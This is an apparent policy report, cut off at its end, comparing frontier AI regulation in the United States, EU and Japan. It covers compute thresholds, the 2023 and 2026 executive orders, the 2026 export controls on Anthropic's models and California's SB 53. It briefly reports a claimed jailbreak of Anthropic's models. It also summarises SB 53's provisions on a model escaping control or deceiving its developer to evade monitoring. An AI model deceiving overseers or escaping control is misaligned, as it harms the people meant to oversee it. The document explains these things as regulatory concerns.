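# How the United States, the European Union and Japan regulate frontier AI, and whether voluntary international codes can connect their rules

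## Frontier AI, binding and voluntary rules, and what it would mean to connect them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The United States, the European Union and Japan all regulate them, but by different means. The United States has relied mainly on executive orders, which are written directives from the president. The EU has the AI Act, a law that carries fines. Japan has a light domestic law, and in 2023, while it chaired the G7 group of large advanced economies, it launched the talks that produced a voluntary international code of conduct. In June 2026, a US order set up a voluntary review of some models before release. The EU's power to fine model developers began that August, and the Japanese government outlined a bill with penalties in November. A handful of companies offer the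 same models in all three places, so both the companies and the governments have an interest in compatible rules. So far, governments have mainly used voluntary codes to try to connect their rules.

### Frontier models and training compute

"Frontier" is a relative word. In its analysis of the 2026 US framework, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, quotes a description that covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A company needs a more precise definition to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it has finished the model, so legislators use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. The usual quantity is training compute, the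 total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

For a language model there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values the model learns) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the six by counting operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. This term is small unless that text is very long relative to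 the model's size.

One common way to estimate training compute is to multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. The news site PPC Land reports a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other common method starts from the hardware and how long it runs. In a second example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip.

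The table below shows where some well-known models fall relative to the legal thresholds. The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission. The model figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Legal line or model |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: above this, a model that generates language, or images from text, counts as general-purpose |
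| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: above this, the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (estimate) |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (estimate) |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 (since revoked); California's SB 53 |

On these numbers GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, is well over the EU's upper line and short of California's.

Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it has become less reliable. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers train larger models. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) appeared, the EU threshold probably covered several existing models and the US threshold none. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines thresholds that move, such as one covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. A harder problem is that capability no longer depends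 only on training compute, because a model can also use more compute while answering, by reasoning at length or trying many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that compensates by using more compute when it answers. None of the compute thresholds it surveys attaches any duty to compute used in answering.

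The US order of June 2026 drops compute as a criterion. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can calculate its own FLOP count but cannot run the classified test, so it has to ask whether its model is covered.

### Hard law, soft law and the steps between

Hard law is legally binding, and some authority can enforce it through penalties or orders. Soft law consists of written norms that are not legally binding, such as declarations, guidelines and codes. The division between them is not clean, because a binding text can be vague, a voluntary one can be very exact, and either may or may not give an outside body the job of checking compliance. Frontier AI rules now fall at several points on the scale from hard to soft law.

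The least binding instrument is a declaration, such as the October 2023 statement in which the G7 leaders called on developers of advanced AI "to commit to the application of the International Code of Conduct" (G7, 2023). A company that ignored this call broke no rule and did not have to explain why.

The Hiroshima code they were promoting is also voluntary, but it has since gained a reporting framework. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts a questionnaire in which companies publish how they apply the code. Nobody can fine a company for giving too little detail, but unlike a declaration, the framework gives customers, journalists and competitors published answers to read.

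Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the legal duties behind it are binding. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may count this in their favour when setting fines. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is a stopgap until the EU approves formal technical standards. Compliance with those standards will carry a legal presumption that a company has met the corresponding duties, which the code does not provide.

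The AI Act itself is binding, and the Commission can enforce it by demanding information, evaluating a model, requiring a company to recall it from the market, and fining the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

Governments often choose the softer forms deliberately because these are quicker to agree, intrude less on sovereignty, and are easier to revise when nobody yet knows the right rule. But legal form is an imperfect guide to how much pressure a company feels. The Center for American Progress calls the American review framework "voluntary" in name only, because the government has other powers over the companies it invites to take part.

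### What an executive order can and cannot do

A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but regulating private companies this way is harder. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that orders on domestic matters usually need an act of Congress. In the classic example of an order that lacked this authority, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. In an opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and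 weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

The two AI orders differ in whether they name a statute as their basis. President Biden's 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, and cited the Defense Production Act, an old law on securing supplies for national defence. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), names no such statute for its review of models. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, argues that the administration had no lawful alternative because courts would have immediately blocked a licensing scheme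 without an existing or new statute to authorise it.

That limit is real but looser than it sounds, since Congress has passed many statutes. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more doubtful, because export law controls the "release" of technology and someone who types a question into a model never sees its code or its weights (its learned parameters). A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument.

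Orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke one with a signature, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

### Who can reach the developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based in California. Their main rivals outside the United States are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The EU has Mistral, in Paris, and Japan has no developer in the leading group.

This gives the US government leverage that the EU and Japan lack. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic barred access by foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so within hours, Rozenshtein recounts, it withdrew both models for everyone, including users in Japan and the EU. About two weeks later, Tech Policy Press reports, Commerce lifted the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners using one of the two models. By then OpenAI had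 confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration. The US also has some leverage over foreign developers through export controls on advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a common regulatory scheme.

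The EU's leverage over AI developers comes from controlling access to its market. The AI Act's duties extend to providers outside the EU that make their models available inside it, as the legal publisher Chambers (2025) notes, and fines based on worldwide turnover give those providers a reason to comply. But the Commission cannot stop an American company from training a model or releasing it elsewhere, and a company that dislikes the terms can launch late in Europe or not at all. The EU's leverage therefore depends on how much a developer wants European customers.

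Japan has the same kind of leverage over a smaller market, and its 2025 law includes no fines. This probably helps explain why Japan has put so much work into an international code. If developers follow one set of practices everywhere, Japan benefits without having to force them to comply.

### Thirty-nine days in late 2023

The American, international and European texts arrived within less than six weeks of each other. Biden's order is dated 30 October 2023. The G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code on the same date, Japanese time, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. On 8 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political deal on the AI Act. ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP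 reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) gives that date; others use 9 December, the date of the press release reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023).

The three texts were at very different stages. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The Hiroshima code was complete, though the leaders promised to review and update it. The European deal concerned a bill that the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and that the Parliament and the Council still had to adopt. The deal already gave voluntary codes a place in the binding law. The European Parliament explained in its notice of the agreement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that developers of the most powerful models could rely on codes of practice to comply until EU standards were ready.

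### Three things that "connecting" could mean

People who want to connect these regimes do not all want the same thing.

The least demanding way to connect the rules is through common terms, meaning that authorities use the same definitions and units even where their rules differ. EU negotiators already aligned their definition of an AI system with the OECD's in the December 2023 deal, according to eucrim's *AI Act*. For frontier models, the EU and California both use the FLOP as their unit, though their main thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The American test of 2026 does not use that unit.

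Regulators could connect their rules further by accepting the same evidence. For example, a developer could test whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon and write one report, which the EU's AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Japan's AI safety institute would each accept under their own rules. Lawyers call the formal version of this mutual recognition. EU law leaves some room for it, because a company outside the code of practice may prove compliance by "other adequate means", and a report written for a foreign authority could presumably be part of the proof. The AI Office could still ask for more. Authorities also have little reason to accept results if they don't trust the methods, and the European Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. In the United States, the cyber benchmark is classified, and the June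 order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but not with foreign regulators.

The most demanding way to connect the rules is for each jurisdiction to impose the same binding duties on developers and have the power to punish those that do not comply. At the federal level in the United States, this would almost certainly require an act of Congress, given the limits on executive orders. A voluntary code cannot create such duties, but legislatures can copy its wording.

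Regimes can have matching duties or shared evidence without having both. Two authorities with identically worded duties may still each insist on running their own tests, and evidence can pass between regimes with quite different duties if the tests measure the same thing. Shared evidence matters most to a company that wants less duplicated work. A government that fears developers will move to wherever the rules are weakest needs matching duties, because shared evidence does little to address that concern.

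## The US executive orders of 2023 and 2026, and how a voluntary review came to restrict releases

President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report on their largest models but gave the government no say over when to release them. President Trump's order of June 2026 requires nothing of developers. Yet within four weeks of the signing, Anthropic had withdrawn two models and OpenAI had limited the release of a third because the administration wanted them to. The text of the June order explains part of this, and export-control law, which the order did not change, explains most of the rest.

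### The 2023 order: reports but no approval

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The act is best known for letting presidents put government orders ahead of private ones. It also lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. Biden's order used this second power, telling the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

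Nobody can test for those abilities before a model exists, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until Commerce wrote a better definition. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA; these models tend to be smaller. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations, but real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their theoretical maximum.

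A developer above the threshold had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training run from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and any steps it had taken to reduce the dangers they found. A separate provision directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

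Biden's order set no automatic consequence for a bad result, so a company could report that its model gave real help with a bioweapon and still release it without violating the order. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls Biden's requirements small compared with what Trump's administration has since assembled. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but the legal texts support it on this point, because telling the government about a model is a much lighter burden than waiting for the government before releasing one.

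### From a 90-day draft to the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. O'Brien (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, writes that the company warned that malicious hackers could use this ability against critical networks, and that officials grew increasingly concerned. By May a draft order was circulating. According to leaked accounts collected in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, it might require developers to hand over new models 90 days before launch.

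PBS reported that Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled the event because he did not like the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by a Washington lobbying firm, finds only two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft had listed the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, but not the Secretary. Ten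 days after the signing, the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models under a different law.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, as published on the White House website, assigns the review of models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the government's signals-intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, even though its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had an arrangement with Anthropic for testing models before launch.

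The agencies had 60 days to develop the classified tests of what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the deadline at 1 August. The section mentions no other kind of danger, so on the published wording it would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking. That wording may not stay a reliable guide for long, because secrecy lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

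The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to choosing the threshold. Just Security reads it as also covering the decision on each model, which makes practical sense because someone has to compare each model's results with the threshold. Developers can ask about a model during development, so a company could learn its status well before launch.

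Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order protects the developer with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and leaks by insiders. It does not specify what officials will do in that time, but Just Security notes that press coverage suggests they will look for vulnerabilities and deal with them before the model goes public.

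The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so early access gives defenders a chance to patch their systems before attackers have the same tool. Another part of the order directs CISA to help agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one.

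Finding flaws faster also requires coordination, because several companies may find the same bug and the software's maker needs time to fix it before the bug becomes public. Section 2 therefore gave the Treasury 30 days to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry, also on a voluntary basis. It is to coordinate scanning, confirm reported vulnerabilities, and prioritise and distribute patches. The clearinghouse provision gives it no role in deciding who may use a model.

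The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the capability benchmark in Trump's order is a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, because it can measure whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. That is a fair criticism of a rule based on compute, but Biden's order could compel developers to hand over their test results, while participation under Trump's is voluntary.

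### What the no-licensing clause covers

The order's best-known sentence states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits the clause to David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser and has long warned of "regulatory capture", where rules end up serving the biggest companies.

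The no-licensing clause is narrower than it first appears. It says that section 3 does not itself create licensing power, but it does not forbid agencies from using power they have from another source. A later clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department, and Commerce already had authority over exports. The order also includes the standard provision that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company facing a licence requirement could not sue under the no-licensing clause and would have to challenge the export control itself.

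### When the 30 days run

The order's 30-day period for government access comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". BGR Group reads it the same way, and Just Security regards reports of a 30-day review before public release as mistaken. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead describes access up to 30 days before developers release their models "more broadly", and O'Brien describes vetting for up to 30 days before public release.

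Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and security firms on 1 October. Under the order, the government could have access from 1 September. The order sets no date for public release, so the partner stage might last a week or a year. Just Security raises the possibility that the government and the developer never release the model to the public.

The May-to-June cut, which reportedly did much to win over the industry, therefore shortened only the first stage. It did not limit the time between release to partners and release to the public, which matters most to a company selling to millions of customers. However, the 30 days are a maximum, and the text does not oblige a developer to change its plans if officials dislike what they find. If a developer releases a model directly to the public, without a partner stage, the two readings have the same effect.

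### The letter of 12 June

Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline on Friday, 12 June, because of a letter the company received at 5:21 that afternoon. Fable 5, intended for general use, had been released that Tuesday, and Mythos 5 was its stronger counterpart for cybersecurity work. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within the United States, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance. The restriction covered every location abroad and every foreign person inside the country. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees.

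The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and destinations, but with an is-informed letter the bureau privately notifies one company that a particular item now needs a licence. The requirement applies from then on, without a draft rule or comment period. The restriction could apply to users inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country.

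The administration gave two reasons. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A developer can fix a jailbreak, or at least make it harder, but has no control over the security of the government's networks. The official may have been referring to work under the June order, which had given agencies until 2 July to take prompt action to defend their systems.

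The other company was Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a potential jailbreak in Fable and reported it first to Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested $13 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with officials on the day of the letter, though he reportedly raised broader concerns about frontier models, not only about Anthropic.

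Anthropic disputed the technical case. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It added that before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release one, because every model has narrow jailbreaks.

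Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with the demonstration could check the company's claim by trying it on GPT-5.5. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The administration has put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable and spoke of lost trust. Sacks also publicly accused the company of recklessness the day after the letter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). The relationship was already bad because the Defense Department had been trying since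 February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". This closely resembled the trusted-partner stage of the June order, except that Anthropic had reached it through a licence requirement rather than by volunteering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. Lutnick tied the decision to commitments by the company, including proactive work to detect and address security problems, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported.

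### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

OpenAI received no such letter, but it changed its launch anyway. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, it explained that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release, Axios reported.

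How much control the government had over the list of early users is less certain. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". O'Brien, reporting the same announcement, wrote that only customers approved by the administration would have access. Sharing a list gives the government much less control than submitting it for approval, although a company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products might treat them as the same. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

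Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a July report by CNBC that both companies' partner lists would now need explicit government approval. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and one of its sources linked the change to Gold Eagle, an AI clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week.

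Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse that section 2 of the order called for. If so, and if CNBC's source is right, the programme has taken on a job that the clearinghouse provision does not mention. Section 3 does cover the selection of partners, but as a collaboration between the two sides. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ..." and that participation is voluntary.

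CNBC's sources were talking about who may use a model early, while the official's denial was about whether a company may release it. Both accounts could be true if the administration is choosing the early users without approving the release. But the Axios report of 8 July describes something very like approval of a release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

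*License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), a legal analysis from July, reported that the voluntary framework's procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished. The agencies finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it, while Senate Democrats attacked the administration's approach as unpredictable. The administration did not release the framework's text.

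The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It also depends on developers choosing to cooperate with Washington, so it was never likely to reach Chinese companies. This weakens the case for holding back American models, because the value of a head start for defenders depends on how long attackers have to wait for a comparable model, and the framework can delay only American ones. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model from Moonshot AI, matched or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July, though one benchmark does not prove equal skill at hacking.

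Other companies have struggled to learn the rules for joining the trusted-partner programme. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but companies were confused about it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by Conner (2026), still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

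### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's approval before it acts and faces a penalty for acting without it. Anthropic was in that position with respect to foreign users for 18 days in June. Commerce used the word "license", required individual applications and threatened penalties. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, in practice it needed the government's approval to serve anyone.

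OpenAI would have faced no legal penalty for refusing the government's request about GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argues that the threat was implicit, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This fits the administration's own account, in which Anthropic turned down a request to pause its release and then received a binding order. After that, no developer could be sure that refusing a request would not lead to an order. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the administration and had been discussing its plans with officials before the launch. But the company's public unhappiness suggests that it would not have chosen to launch this way on its own.

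The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together did. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to how the government exercises this power. It warns, as a hypothetical, that without public criteria officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It says that experts across the political spectrum use the licensing label, but Adam Conner wrote both its article and the Lawfare article, so the two should not count as independent support.

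Just Security's analysis, published soon after the signing, instead predicted that the leading companies would welcome an informal partnership with the White House, because the government could protect their position and label them and their customers as trusted. Smaller companies would have to seek officials' favour to get the same status. The analysis quotes the law firm A&O Shearman's early advice that clients engage "proactively" with agencies to position themselves for designation. The confusion over the partner programme supports the warning about missing criteria. The prediction that large developers would be content has proved less accurate, since Anthropic lost its two newest products for more than two weeks and OpenAI publicly objected to its own restricted launch.

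Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Trump's allies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". After Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that such restrictions were how to lose the AI race. Sacks had helped put the no-licensing clause into the order, so his objections suggest that the practice had moved away from what at least one of the order's architects intended.

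The administration's best evidence against the licensing label is that all three models reached the public within weeks, and that no statute or order requires a developer to seek permission before every release. A company could in principle launch a covered model without telling anyone, but it could not know whether a letter would follow. The label therefore fits Anthropic's case legally and GPT-5.6's in practice. Whether it fits later models is harder to judge, because the document that would show what developers have agreed to is secret.

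A formal licensing system would in some ways be easier on companies, because it would normally have written criteria, a deadline for decisions, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to this in its 12 June statement, where it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Members of Congress have introduced early bills on the subject.

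### Sharing models with foreign governments

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. Before June, they could do so by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards alongside American officials in the weeks before its launch. Testing by several governments is one of the more practical ways to connect national rules, because each can see the evidence itself instead of relying on another's report.

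The published order does not ban foreign testing. Its confidentiality terms apply to the access that developers give the US government, and they seem mainly to protect the developer, since they cover subjects such as intellectual property and insider risk. The order also does not restrict trusted partners to Americans, so a foreign testing institute could perhaps qualify by arguing that its work promotes secure innovation. But if the government must approve each partner, as CNBC's sources described, the institute would need US approval to see a model that it could previously have seen by asking the developer. The unpublished framework could ban foreign testing, require approval for it or not address it.

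Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because even if a developer is allowed to share its model, it may not be allowed to share the results of the NSA's classified tests. A European or Japanese regulator might then have to repeat those tests without being able to check whether its own versions measured the same thing.

Export controls can block a foreign institute's access to a model completely, whatever the framework contains. While the June letter was in force, giving such an institute access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have required a licence. The partial reopening on 26 June did not obviously help, since DW describes its beneficiaries as American cybersecurity firms. Commerce has lifted those controls, but it could send a similar letter about another model at any time. The EU could then demand access to a model that US law forbade the developer to hand over. The section on the AI Act covers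 the European Commission's efforts to see Mythos.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes an administration that judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race, and no longer mainly by shared values and security interests. At the G7 summit in June, the idea that countries need "tech sovereignty" so as not to rely on American companies was prominent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, although leaders also knew that they could not do without the best models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the restrictions conflict with the administration's own campaign to export American AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversal at the end of June did not repair the damage. It calls the policy volatile and says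 that it undercuts global safety and governance. A foreign testing institute can plan around a strict rule, for example by applying for licences early, much more easily than around a private letter that can arrive three days after a launch.

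## Binding frontier AI laws in California and New York, and the dispute over federal pre-emption

In the United States, frontier developers' binding safety duties come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. President Trump's administration has spent the past year trying to replace state AI laws with a single national policy, but both laws have survived so far.

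### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has begun training such a model is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a plan for independent audits.

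The duties centre on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

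A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for such dangers, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. The statute lists the topics but leaves the content to the company, which could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply. However, the company must then follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to do so or for making materially false statements about the framework. So a precise framework exposes a company to more liability than a vague one.

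Every frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include in this report summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, including models that have not been released to the public.

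Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model or a thief taking its weights, qualify only if someone is hurt as a result. No injury is needed if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

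SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

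The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

### New York's version

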